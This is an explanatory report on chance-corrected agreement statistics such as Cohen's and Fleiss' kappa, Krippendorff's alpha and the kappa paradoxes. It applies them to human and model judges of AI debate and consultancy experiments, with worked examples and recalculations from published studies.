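# Chance-corrected agreement statistics for judging AI debates and their known paradoxes

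## Why correct judges' agreement for chance?

Chance-corrected agreement statistics measure how much more often independent judges reach the same verdict than they would if they ignored the cases. Psychologists and content analysts have used these statistics since the 1950s, and researchers now also apply them to AI debates, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The best known are Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. They matter most when the question has no answer key, because nobody can then mark a judge right or wrong, and agreement is one of the few things left to measure.

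### Debate, consultancy and the missing answer key

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who wins. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still pick out the honest side.

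In a debate on a moral or policy question, one system argues for a motion (Proposition) and the other argues against it (Opposition). The judge may be a person or a language model. The verdict is the judge's choice of winner, a score, or a winner with a stated confidence.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2023, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). The paper also reports that in later experiments, human and model judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

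"Less accurate" presupposes a right answer, and most debate experiments have one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about little-known technologies in which one of two statements was true. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is about training but uses a similar measure, whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers correctly. The other common figure is the win rate, the share of debates that the judge awards to a particular debater. It needs no answer key, but it measures how persuasive the debater is and gives little information about the judging.

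*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) follows a suggestion in the original debate proposal to try the method on moral questions. In one scenario, a patient's insurance will not cover a life-saving operation, and the debate is over whether the doctor should operate anyway and pay for the supplies. The paper notes that judge accuracy cannot be computed here because there is no agreed list of right answers. A researcher can still check whether a second judge, reading the same debate, would reach the same verdict. Agreement would not prove the verdict good, since judges can share a prejudice, but a verdict that depends on who is judging is a poor training signal and a poor guide to policy.

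### Verdicts as a grid

The data for any agreement statistic form a grid, with a row for each debate and a column for each judge. Here is an invented example with six debates and three judges, where P stands for a Proposition win and O for an Opposition win.

| Debate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Pairs of judges that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | P | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | P | P | O | 1 of 3 |
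| 3 | O | O | O | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | P | O | P | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | P | P | P | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | O | P | P | 1 of 3 |

The cells could instead hold graded scores, such as 1 to 10 for how convincing Proposition was. Counting exact matches would then treat a 7 and an 8 as no closer than a 2 and a 9, so graded scores need statistics that account for how far apart the scores are.

Every judge in this grid rates every debate, so the design is crossed. In a nested design, each debate has its own judges, so judges A, B and C might read debate 1 while three other people read debate 2. Some designs mix the two, with sets of judges that overlap from one debate to the next. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, points out that a crossed design requires more ratings but lets the researcher detect systematic differences between judges and allow for them. In a nested design,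 a lenient judge is hard to distinguish from a strong Proposition case.

Model judges are cheap enough that each one can judge every debate. People are slower, and there can be good reasons to show each person only one debate. Carro and colleagues did this in 2026 so that one debate would not influence how a person judged the next. If each debate also has only one judge, agreement cannot be computed because no debate has two verdicts to compare. Carro and colleagues describe a single judge per instance as the practice in existing debate experiments, which partly explains why agreement figures for debates are scarce.

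### Observed agreement and chance agreement

Observed agreement, written Po, is the share of judge pairs that give the same verdict on the same debate. With two judges, it is the share of debates on which they agree. A larger panel often splits, so the calculation compares judges pair by pair. The invented grid has 18 pairs, three for each debate, and 12 agree, so Po is 0.67.

Two judges who picked winners by tossing fair coins would still agree on half the debates. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why raw agreement percentages are not comparable across studies. The first is the number of categories. If the judges chose at random among three verdicts, such as a win for either side or a tie, they would agree only a third of the time. The second is how evenly the judges use the categories. If each judge names Proposition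 the winner in 90% of debates, picked at random, they will both choose Proposition in 81% of debates and Opposition in 1%, which gives 82% agreement by chance alone.

The agreement that would arise if judges gave their verdicts without regard to the particular debate is chance agreement, Pe. The usual correction, which Artstein and Poesio show to be common to several coefficients, is

(Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

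The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the invented grid, with fair coins as the baseline, the result is (0.67 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.33, so the judges achieved a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Fair coins may be the wrong baseline, though. Each judge in the grid chose Proposition in four debates out of six. Two judges who chose Proposition at random two-thirds of the time would agree in 4/9 + 1/9 of debates, or about 56%. With this baseline, the corrected value falls to 0.25, even though the verdicts are the same. Kappa, alpha and related statistics differ largely in how they estimate Pe, and much of the argument about them concerns that estimate.

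A value of 1 means that every pair of judges agreed. A value of 0 means that the judges agreed exactly as often as chance predicts, which can happen at a Po of 50% or of 82%. A negative value means that they agreed less often than chance predicts. Artstein and Poesio give a case in which two raters both use one category 95% of the time, so that Pe is 90.5%. Even an observed agreement of 90% then gives a corrected value of about −0.05. Large negative values require systematic disagreement, such as between two judges who apply opposite standards. With two judges and a Pe of 50%, the lowest possible value is −1. Three judges choosing between two verdicts cannot reach −1, because at least two of them must always agree.

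The correction can be large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human raters on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51, which is about half of the attainable agreement beyond chance. Chance doesn't account for the whole gap, because the raw percentage leaves out comparisons that people had called ties.

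### One judge's consistency is a different quantity

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers also run one judge several times on the same material to measure its consistency, also known as self-reliability or test-retest reliability. The results fit in the same kind of grid, with repeats in place of judges, and the same formula applies. However, consistency is different from agreement between judges, because a judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with all the others.

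A judge can also be consistent for a bad reason. Norman and colleagues observe that a judge that always favours whichever answer comes first would have a perfect test-retest score. Two of the models they tested partly fit this pattern, with reliability above 0.95 and a marked preference for one position.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict, so about 86% went with it. The two judges matched each other on only 76% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Calculating from these two published figures gives a chance agreement of about 51%. Agreement between judges also changes with the wording of their instructions. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested models that applied written rules to Korean customer-support dialogues. For one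 type of rule in one test set, the mean kappa between models from different providers was 0.51 with the rules in Korean and 0.78 with the same rules in English.

"Consistency" has no single definition either. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran a judge model three times on MT-Bench and found the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of cases. Yagubyan's measure, the share of runs that agree with the majority, could be as high as 87% for the same judge, because a two-to-one split counts as two-thirds consistent (again calculated from the published figure). So one has to find out what a consistency figure measures before correcting it for chance.

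### Repeated verdicts on moral questions

The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion, and kept the 145 on which all four debater models held the same stance when the wording changed. That filter probably favours questions on which language models have settled views. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every session by choosing between two stances.

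The sessions used three formats. In consultancy, the consultant argued sometimes for one stance and sometimes for the other, and the judge gave eight verdicts per scenario. In sequential debate, the second speaker saw the first speaker's argument before replying, and the judge gave twelve verdicts per scenario. In simultaneous debate, both sides wrote each round without seeing the other's current argument, and the judge read each of twelve debates in two orders, for a total of 24 verdicts.

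Carro and colleagues report average consistency of 77.7% for consultancy, 85.9% for sequential debate and 84.5% for simultaneous debate. They give no formula, but they label 50% as minimal consistency in their appendix, which fits a measure of how many verdicts match the most common one. That share cannot fall below half when there are two stances. The share of pairs of verdicts that agree could fall lower. If eight verdicts split evenly, 12 of the 28 pairs agree, or 43%.

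Coin flips would score well above 50% on the share of the most common verdict, because whichever side happens to come up more often counts as the majority. Eight tosses of a fair coin split 4–4 only 27% of the time, and the average majority share over all possible outcomes is 63.7%. For any even number of tosses n, the average is 1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1), where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n tosses. This average shrinks towards 50% as n grows, so chance raises the share most for consultancy, which has the fewest verdicts per scenario.

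The last two columns below are calculations from the published averages, not figures that Carro and colleagues report.

| Format | Verdicts per scenario | Reported consistency | Expected from fair coin flips | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 63.7% | 0.39 |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61.3% | 0.64 |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58.1% | 0.63 |

After correction for chance, sequential debate's small lead over simultaneous debate nearly disappears. Consultancy trailed the two debate formats by seven or eight percentage points before the correction, and its corrected value is only about three-fifths of either format's.

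The debaters changed between repeats, and the stance each defended could change too, so these results are not enough to conclude that debate makes the judge more consistent. If a judge in consultancy believed every consultant, it would side with each stance four times out of eight, for a consistency of 50% and a corrected value of −0.38. Some of consultancy's lower consistency may therefore come from the judge hearing only one side and going along with it. A judge who ignored the arguments and always voted its prior opinion would score a perfect 1. Carro and colleagues take the high consistency as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs weighed heavily.

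The number of verdicts also affects how often a judge is unanimous. Some scenarios reached 100% consistency under consultancy and sequential debate, but none did under simultaneous debate. A judge who picked one stance with probability 0.9 each time would be unanimous over eight verdicts in 43% of scenarios, but over 24 verdicts in only 8%. But 8% of the 145 scenarios is about a dozen, so the larger number of verdicts may not fully explain why none were unanimous under simultaneous debate. If the judge somewhat favored the argument in one position in the order, swapping the order could also have produced a few contrary verdicts in nearly every scenario.

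Using a fair coin as the baseline assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely by chance. Many of the scenarios end in a yes-or-no question about doing something dubious, and a judge who tends to answer "no" would need a higher baseline. Correcting for this tendency would require the individual verdicts rather than the averages.

The corrected values are also not kappas. They are calculated from the majority's share of the verdicts, whereas kappa is calculated from the share of matching pairs, and the results can differ considerably. If eight verdicts split 6–2, the majority share is 75%, which corrects to 0.31 against coin flips. Only 16 of the 28 pairs match, which corrects to 0.14. Because a single model did all the judging, neither measure can show whether a second judge would have reached the same verdicts.

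## How are kappa and alpha computed from win-or-lose verdicts?

In 1955 Scott pointed out that if chance agreement is calculated by treating every verdict as equally likely, researchers can inflate the corrected score by adding categories that nobody uses. Two judges who agree on 90% of debates score 0.80 when there are two possible verdicts. If the ballot also offers a tie, and neither judge ever picks it, chance agreement (Pe) drops from 1/2 to 1/3 and the same verdicts score 0.85. According to Artstein and Poesio, Scott's solution was to use the judges' verdicts to estimate how often each category would turn up by chance. Cohen, Fleiss and Krippendorff did the same, but their coefficients differ in how they calculate Pe from the judges' marginals, which are the overall shares in which judges use each verdict.

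### Cohen's kappa for two judges

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 as an alternative to Scott's coefficient, though *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) mentions a kappa-like statistic in Francis Galton's 1892 book on fingerprints. Cohen's kappa applies to two judges who sort the same cases using the same set of categories.

Suppose two judges each read the same 100 debates, with these invented results:

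| | Judge B: Opposition | Judge B: Proposition | Total for Judge A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: Opposition | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Judge A: Proposition | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total for Judge B | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The judges agree in the top left and bottom right cells, so Po is (40 + 50) / 100, or 0.90.

Pe comes from the totals at the edges of the table. Judge A chose Opposition in 45% of debates, and so did Judge B. If each judge kept that habit but handed out verdicts without regard to the debate, both would choose Opposition in 0.45 × 0.45 of debates, or 20.25%. Both would choose Proposition in 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25%. Adding the two gives a Pe of 0.505. Kappa is then

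(0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.395 / 0.495 = 0.80

so the judges achieved about 80% of the agreement that was available beyond chance.

The same number comes out of the disagreements, which is sometimes the easier way to think about it. The judges disagreed on 10 debates, and chance predicts 49.5 disagreements. One minus 10/49.5 is again 0.80. For a two-by-two table there is also a shortcut that skips Po and Pe. If the cells, read row by row, are a, b, c and d, then

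kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

which here is 2 × (2,000 − 25) / (2,475 + 2,475), or 3,950 / 4,950.

Pe is the agreement that two judges with these marginals would reach if their verdicts were statistically independent. A Pe of 0.505 does not mean that the judges guessed on half the debates. Nobody knows how often they guessed, and it can't be worked out from the table. Artstein and Poesio note that the independence assumption has drawn considerable criticism. Kappa is best read as a comparison with a hypothetical pair of judges, not as a count of lucky matches.

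Kappa is also undefined if both judges name Opposition the winner of every debate, because Po and Pe are then both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Software may return an error or a blank even though the judges never disagreed.

### Scott's pi and the pooled marginals

Scott's pi has the same formula and the same Po as kappa, but it uses one set of marginals, pooled across both judges. In the table above, the two judges gave 200 verdicts in total, 90 for Opposition and 110 for Proposition. The pooled shares are 45% and 55%, the same as each judge's own, so pi equals kappa here.

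The two coefficients differ when one judge favours a side more than the other does. In another invented example, two judges each decide the same 100 debates. Judge A chooses Proposition in 80 of them and Judge B in only 30. They agree on 50 debates, with both choosing Proposition in 30 and Opposition in 20. In the other 50, Judge A chooses Proposition and Judge B chooses Opposition.

For Cohen's kappa, Pe is 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.38, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.62 = 0.19, which is modestly above chance. For Scott's pi, the pooled share for Proposition is 55%, so Pe is 0.505 and pi is −0.01, which is about chance level.

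With two possible verdicts, the gap between the two values of Pe is always half the square of the difference between the judges' shares. Here that is 0.50² / 2, or 0.125. A ten-point difference in shares would move Pe by only 0.005, so the choice often makes little practical difference. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders put 30% and 40% of items in one category and agreed on 70% of them, so kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341. They also show that pi is never larger than kappa, and that the two are equal only when the judges' marginals are identical.

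Artstein and Poesio argue that whether a researcher should use kappa or pi depends on what "chance" is supposed to mean. Kappa uses the chance agreement of the particular coders who produced the data, while pi uses that of arbitrary coders. They reject the common advice that pi is valid only when the judges have similar marginals, and hold that the size of the gap between the judges should not affect the choice.

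For debates, I'd expect the question to turn on whether the judges are replaceable.

Kappa suits a study that compares one named model with one human expert, because their separate habits are part of what is being compared. If the two judges stand in for anyone who might have judged, a habit that only one of them has is a form of unreliability, and pi counts it as such. Krippendorff and, following him, Craggs and McGee Wood went further and argued that coefficients of Cohen's type are unsuitable for measuring agreement at all.

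### Fleiss' kappa for panels

Joseph Fleiss, a biostatistician, built his 1971 coefficient for panels on the share of agreeing pairs. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, set out the derivation. If J judges rate a debate and x of them choose a given verdict, those x judges form x(x − 1)/2 agreeing pairs, out of J(J − 1)/2 pairs in all. Agreement on one debate is therefore

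the sum over verdicts of x(x − 1), divided by J(J − 1)

and Po is the average over all debates. With three judges, a 2–1 split gives (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2), or one third.

Fleiss computed Pe by pooling all the judges' verdicts, squaring each category's share of the total, and adding the squares. In the previous section's grid of six debates and three judges, Proposition received 12 of the 18 verdicts, so Pe is (12/18)² + (6/18)², or 0.556. The corrected value of 0.25 in that section, which used the two-thirds baseline, was therefore a Fleiss' kappa.

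The name "Fleiss' kappa" is misleading because pooling is Scott's method. With only two judges, Fleiss' formula gives Scott's pi. For the pair who chose Proposition 80 and 30 times, Fleiss' kappa is −0.01 and Cohen's kappa is 0.19. Artstein and Poesio call the name unfortunate and say it has caused much confusion, including in later work presented as extending Cohen's kappa that actually reported Fleiss' coefficient.

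Fleiss' kappa needs only the number of votes for each side in each debate, not who cast them. Cohen's kappa can't be computed from these counts because they don't include each judge's own marginals. Fleiss' kappa can therefore be used in some nested designs. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) points out that different people may rate different items, as long as every item has the same number of raters.

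Conger (1980) and Davies and Fleiss (1982) published a genuine extension of Cohen's kappa to panels. It keeps Po as the share of agreeing pairs but calculates Pe for each pair of judges from their own marginals, then averages the results.

An invented panel of three judges shows how Fleiss' kappa and the Cohen-type panel kappa can differ. The judges would all rank ten debates in the same order by the strength of Proposition's case, but they differ on how strong that case must be to win. Judge A gives Proposition the win in 8 debates, Judge B in the strongest 5 of those, and Judge C in the strongest 2. Four debates are unanimous and six split 2–1, so Po is (4 + 6/3) / 10, or 0.60. Proposition gets half of all the verdicts, so Fleiss' Pe is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.20. The three pairs of judges have chance agreements of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.32, which average 0.44, so the Cohen-type panel kappa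 is 0.16 / 0.56, or 0.29.

For win-or-lose verdicts, the two versions of Pe differ by 2s²/J, where J is the number of judges and s² is the sample variance, across judges, of the share of verdicts each gives to Proposition. The choice between them therefore matters less as the panel grows, provided these shares don't become more varied.

Some researchers instead compute Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges and report the average. Artstein and Poesio prefer the panel coefficients for an overall figure. The separate pairwise values are still useful, because one eccentric judge can lower the overall figure for a panel whose other members agree well.

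### Krippendorff's alpha with complete data

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. For nominal verdicts, meaning categories with no order or distance between them, any two different verdicts count as one full disagreement. The coefficient also handles missing ratings and graded scores, but a complete grid of wins and losses needs only its simplest form.

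Krippendorff arranges the verdicts in a coincidence matrix, which tabulates pairs of verdicts and drops the judges' identities. With two judges, each debate goes in twice, once in each order. A debate on which Judge A chose Opposition and Judge B chose Proposition adds one to the Opposition–Proposition cell and one to the Proposition–Opposition cell. The first example, with 100 debates, gives this matrix:

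| | Opposition | Proposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Proposition | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The total is now the number of verdicts, 200, instead of the number of debates. With larger panels, each ordered pair counts for 1/(J − 1), so that every verdict still contributes exactly one to the total. For two categories, alpha is

1 − (n − 1) × m / (n₁ × n₂)

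where n is the total number of verdicts, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers for each side, and m is the count in one of the two mismatch cells. Here that is 1 − 199 × 10 / (90 × 110), or 0.799. Scott's pi for the same data, to three decimals, is 0.798.

The small difference comes from how each method calculates the chance that two randomly drawn verdicts match. Fleiss squared the pooled shares, which is equivalent to putting the first verdict back before drawing the second, so a verdict can be matched with itself. Krippendorff drew the second verdict from the n − 1 that remain. In the grid with 12 Proposition verdicts out of 18, this makes the chance of drawing two for Proposition 12/18 × 11/17 instead of 12/18 × 12/18. The chance of a match for either side drops from 0.556 to 0.529, and the coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

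For complete data the relation is exact. Do is the same as 1 − Po. De is slightly larger than Fleiss' 1 − Pe, by a factor of n/(n − 1). It follows that

1 − alpha = (1 − kappa) × (n − 1)/n

or, rearranged,

alpha = kappa + (1 − kappa)/n

where kappa is Fleiss' kappa. Alpha is therefore never below Fleiss' kappa, and the two meet at 1, when all the judges agree. If someone shuffled all the verdicts at random among the cells of the grid, alpha would average exactly zero, while Fleiss' kappa would average −1/(n − 1).

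That correction matters only in small studies. In Krippendorff's example, two observers sort ten items into two classes and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, while Scott's pi for the same data is 0.048. The table below collects the examples. All values except Krippendorff's 0.095 were calculated for this report. For three judges, the Cohen column shows the panel version.

| Example | Verdicts (n) | Po | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi or Fleiss' kappa | Alpha |
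|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg and Owen, 10 items | 20 | 0.60 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| Three judges, 6 debates | 18 | 0.67 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.292 |
| Three judges with different bars, 10 debates | 30 | 0.60 | 0.286 | 0.200 | 0.227 |
| Two judges, same marginals, 100 debates | 200 | 0.90 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| Two judges, different marginals, 100 debates | 200 | 0.50 | 0.194 | −0.010 | −0.005 |

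Once a study has a few hundred verdicts, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are the same or nearly the same to two decimal places. Cohen's kappa can still differ substantially from both, because more data doesn't remove a real difference between the judges' marginals.

### A jury of six models

Published debate studies often report how votes split without computing any of these coefficients. For example, *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on six policy motions, with ten leading language models of the time as debaters. It mainly studied overconfidence. After each round, the debaters privately bet from 0 to 100 on their own chances of winning. A jury of six model judges then decided each debate.

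The jury was unanimous in 23 of the 60 debates, or 38.3%, which the paper calls poor. It split 5–1 in 11 debates, 4–2 in 19 and 3–3 in 7. The number of agreeing pairs and the comparison with coin flips in this table were calculated from those published counts.

| Split | Debates | Agreeing pairs per debate (of 15) | Agreeing pairs in total | Debates expected from six fair coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
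| 6–0 | 23 | 15 | 345 | 1.9 |
| 5–1 | 11 | 10 | 110 | 11.3 |
| 4–2 | 19 | 7 | 133 | 28.1 |
| 3–3 | 7 | 6 | 42 | 18.8 |
| All | 60 | | 630 of 900 | |

Po is 630/900, which is exactly 0.70.

The unanimity rate makes the jury look worse than that because six judges are much less likely than two to all agree. Two judges with the same pairwise agreement would have been unanimous in 70% of debates. Six fair coins all land the same way 2 times in 64, or 3.1%, so the jury was unanimous about twelve times as often as coins would be. The unanimity rate also discards most of the information in the votes, since a 5–1 split and a 3–3 split both count as failures. A six-member jury with a Po of 0.70 could be unanimous in anywhere from 10% of debates, if the rest were all 5–1, to 50%, if the rest were all 3–3.

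Fleiss' kappa also requires the share of all 360 votes that went to Opposition, which the paper does not report. It does report that Opposition won 43 of the 60 debates, which is enough to set limits on that share.

Opposition's share of the votes is highest if its wins were as lopsided and its losses as narrow as possible. It would then have won all 23 unanimous debates, all 11 that split 5–1 and 9 of those that split 4–2. It would have lost the other ten 4–2 debates, as well as the seven 3–3 debates under whatever rule broke the ties. That gives Opposition 138 + 55 + 36 votes from its wins, 20 from its 4–2 losses and 21 from the ties, for a total of 270, or 75%.

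At the other extreme, all the ties went to Opposition, and Proposition's 17 wins were all unanimous. Opposition then has 36 votes from the six remaining unanimous debates, 55 from the 5–1 splits, 76 from the 4–2 splits and 21 from the ties, for a total of 188, or about 52%.

| Opposition's share of votes | Pe | Fleiss' kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.2% (lowest possible) | 0.501 | 0.399 | 0.400 |
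| 63.2% (margins alike for both sides) | 0.535 | 0.355 | 0.357 |
| 75.0% (highest possible) | 0.625 | 0.200 | 0.202 |

The middle row is only an illustration, which assumes that each kind of split favoured Opposition in the same proportion as the debates overall, 43 to 17. The outer rows are firm limits, so Fleiss' kappa for this jury lies between about 0.20 and 0.40. A more lopsided vote raises Pe and lowers kappa, even though Po is 0.70 in every row.

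These figures are more mixed than the description of unanimity as "poor" suggests. The jury agreed far more often than fair coins would, and far more often than coins weighted 75% towards Opposition, which would be unanimous in about 18% of debates. But the jury achieved only a fifth to two-fifths of the agreement possible beyond chance. Publishing the total vote for each side would have reduced that range to a single value.

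The jury also had two copies of each of three models, and copies of the same model are not independent judges. Of the 15 pairs in each debate, 3 match a model with its own copy and 12 match different models. The published splits limit how often each kind of pair can have agreed. A 5–1 split, for example, means that exactly one model's copies disagreed with each other. Applying this reasoning to all four kinds of split shows that copies of the same model agreed in somewhere between 61% and 90% of cases, and different models in between 65% and 72%.

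The 0.70 may slightly overstate how often different models agree. If copies of the same model agreed as often as the vote splits allow, agreement between different models would be 0.65. With 63.2% of votes for Opposition, the chance-corrected value would then fall from 0.35 to 0.25.

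## Why can kappa be low when judges agree on most debates?

Two judges who agree on 90 of 100 debates can have a kappa of 0.80, as in the previous section's first example, or a kappa below zero. Most of the difference comes from how evenly they divide their verdicts between the two sides. In that example, both judges chose Opposition in 40 debates and Proposition in 50. Suppose they instead agree on Opposition in 88 debates and on Proposition in only 2, and the other 10 debates split 5 and 5 as before.

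| | Judge B: Opposition | Judge B: Proposition | Total for Judge A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: Opposition | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Judge A: Proposition | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total for Judge B | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Po is still 0.90, but each judge now chooses Opposition in 93% of debates. Two judges choosing at that rate would agree by chance in 0.93² + 0.07² of debates, or 87%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870), or 0.23. Kappa is low because the judges' 10 disagreements are only slightly fewer than the 13 expected by chance, whereas 49.5 were expected in the balanced example.

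Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, in the first of two articles titled *High agreement but low kappa*. Hsu (2023), in *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*, reproduces two of their tables in which two raters agree on 85% of cases. Kappa is 0.70 when the raters use both categories about equally and 0.32 when most cases fall into one. The 1990 article also described a separate paradox, in which kappa is higher for judges whose leanings differ more.

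### When one side wins nearly every debate

Prevalence has little effect on kappa until the verdicts become very uneven. This table holds agreement at 90% and assumes both judges have the same marginals.

| Share of verdicts for the more common side | Pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.905 | −0.05 |

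Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest using a different coefficient once the prevalence of one category passes 60%. That threshold looks too low, since a 60–40 split lowers kappa by only about 0.01 here and most of the fall comes after 80%.

In their second article, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for each category. In the lopsided example, the two judges gave a total of 186 Opposition verdicts, and the other judge agreed with 176 of them (95%). They gave only 14 Proposition verdicts, and the other judge agreed with 4 of them (29%). In the balanced example, the two figures are 89% and 91%. Overall agreement is 90% in both examples, but in the lopsided one, a Proposition verdict from one judge is a poor guide to what the other judge decided.

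With so few Proposition verdicts, a handful of debates can also change kappa substantially. If both judges had given Opposition the two debates they gave to Proposition, kappa would be −0.05. If they had instead agreed on Proposition in two more debates, kappa would be 0.39. Agreement is 90% in every case. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa has large standard errors when prevalence is very uneven. The usual large-sample standard error here is about 0.06 for the balanced table and 0.17 for the lopsided one.

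### When the judges lean in different directions

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate the bias paradox in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* by comparing tables with the same 60% agreement. Two of these tables appear below, with their categories relabelled as debate verdicts.

| | Both Opposition | A Opposition, B Proposition | A Proposition, B Opposition | Both Proposition | Kappa |
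|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges lean to Opposition | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.13 |
| The judges lean opposite ways | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.26 |

Judge A chooses Opposition in 60% of debates in both rows. Judge B chooses it in 70% in the top row and 30% in the bottom row. The gap between the judges is wider in the bottom row (30 points rather than 10), yet kappa is twice as high there.

Kappa increases because chance agreement (Pe) falls. Judges who lean the same way agree by chance more often than judges who lean opposite ways. Pe is 0.54 in the top row and 0.46 in the bottom row, so the same 60% agreement is further above chance in the bottom row.

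Let a judge's lean be the share of their verdicts for Opposition minus the share for Proposition. The agreement expected by chance (Pe) is above one half when two judges lean the same way, exactly one half when either has a lean of zero, and below one half when they lean opposite ways. For any fixed observed agreement (Po) below 1, kappa is therefore lowest when the judges lean the same way and highest when they lean opposite ways. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* gives a simple version of this result for two categories, with three examples at 80% agreement that have kappas of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.62. Matthijs Warrens had earlier proved the general result for two or more categories in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010).

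Kappa is higher in the bottom row because Judge B's verdicts follow Judge A's more closely there, even though Judge B has a much higher bar for an Opposition win. In the top row, Judge B chose Opposition in 75% of the debates that Judge A gave to Opposition and in 62.5% of the rest, a difference of 12.5 points. In the bottom row, the figures are 42% and 12.5%, a difference of 29 points. The higher kappa still looks perverse if agreement is supposed to include agreement on how often each side deserves to win.

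*On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* suggests that opposite leanings are rare in practice because researchers tend to use experts or train their observers. Opposite leanings may be more common among debate judges, especially if a study combines people with language models and they have had no common training in the task.

### The prevalence and bias indices

In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced two indices that separate these effects. If a, b, c and d are the four cells of the table, read row by row, and N is the number of debates, then

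PI = (a − d) / N

BI = (b − c) / N

The prevalence index (PI) is the share of debates that both judges gave to Opposition minus the share that both gave to Proposition. It equals the average of the two judges' leans. The bias index (BI) is one judge's share of Opposition verdicts minus the other's. The sign of each index depends only on which side and which judge come first in the table.

The indices lead to an exact formula for kappa. Judge A's lean is (a + b − c − d)/N, which is PI + BI. Judge B's is (a + c − b − d)/N, or PI − BI. A judge with lean L chooses Opposition with a share of (1 + L)/2 and Proposition with a share of (1 − L)/2, so

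Pe = (1 + PI + BI)(1 + PI − BI)/4 + (1 − PI − BI)(1 − PI + BI)/4

Multiplying out the brackets gives

Pe = (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2

Substituting this into (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), and multiplying the top and bottom by 2, gives

kappa = (2Po − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For the lopsided example, PI is 0.86 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.7396)/0.2604, or 0.23, as before. For the judges who lean opposite ways, PI is −0.10 and BI is 0.30, so kappa is 0.28/1.08, or 0.26.

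When the prevalence index (PI) and the bias index (BI) are both zero, kappa equals 2Po − 1, where Po is the observed agreement. This value is called PABAK. For a given Po, kappa falls as PI moves away from zero in either direction and rises as BI does, as long as the judges disagree on some debates.

The formula also shows that the standard illustration of the bias paradox mixes the effects of prevalence and bias. Kappa is 0.13 for the judges who both lean to Opposition and 0.26 for those who lean opposite ways, but the latter pair's verdicts are more evenly divided as well as more biased, with a PI of −0.10 rather than 0.30. Reducing only the size of PI from 0.30 to 0.10 would raise kappa from 0.13 to 0.20, and the increase in BI accounts for the remaining rise to 0.26, so prevalence and bias contribute about equally.

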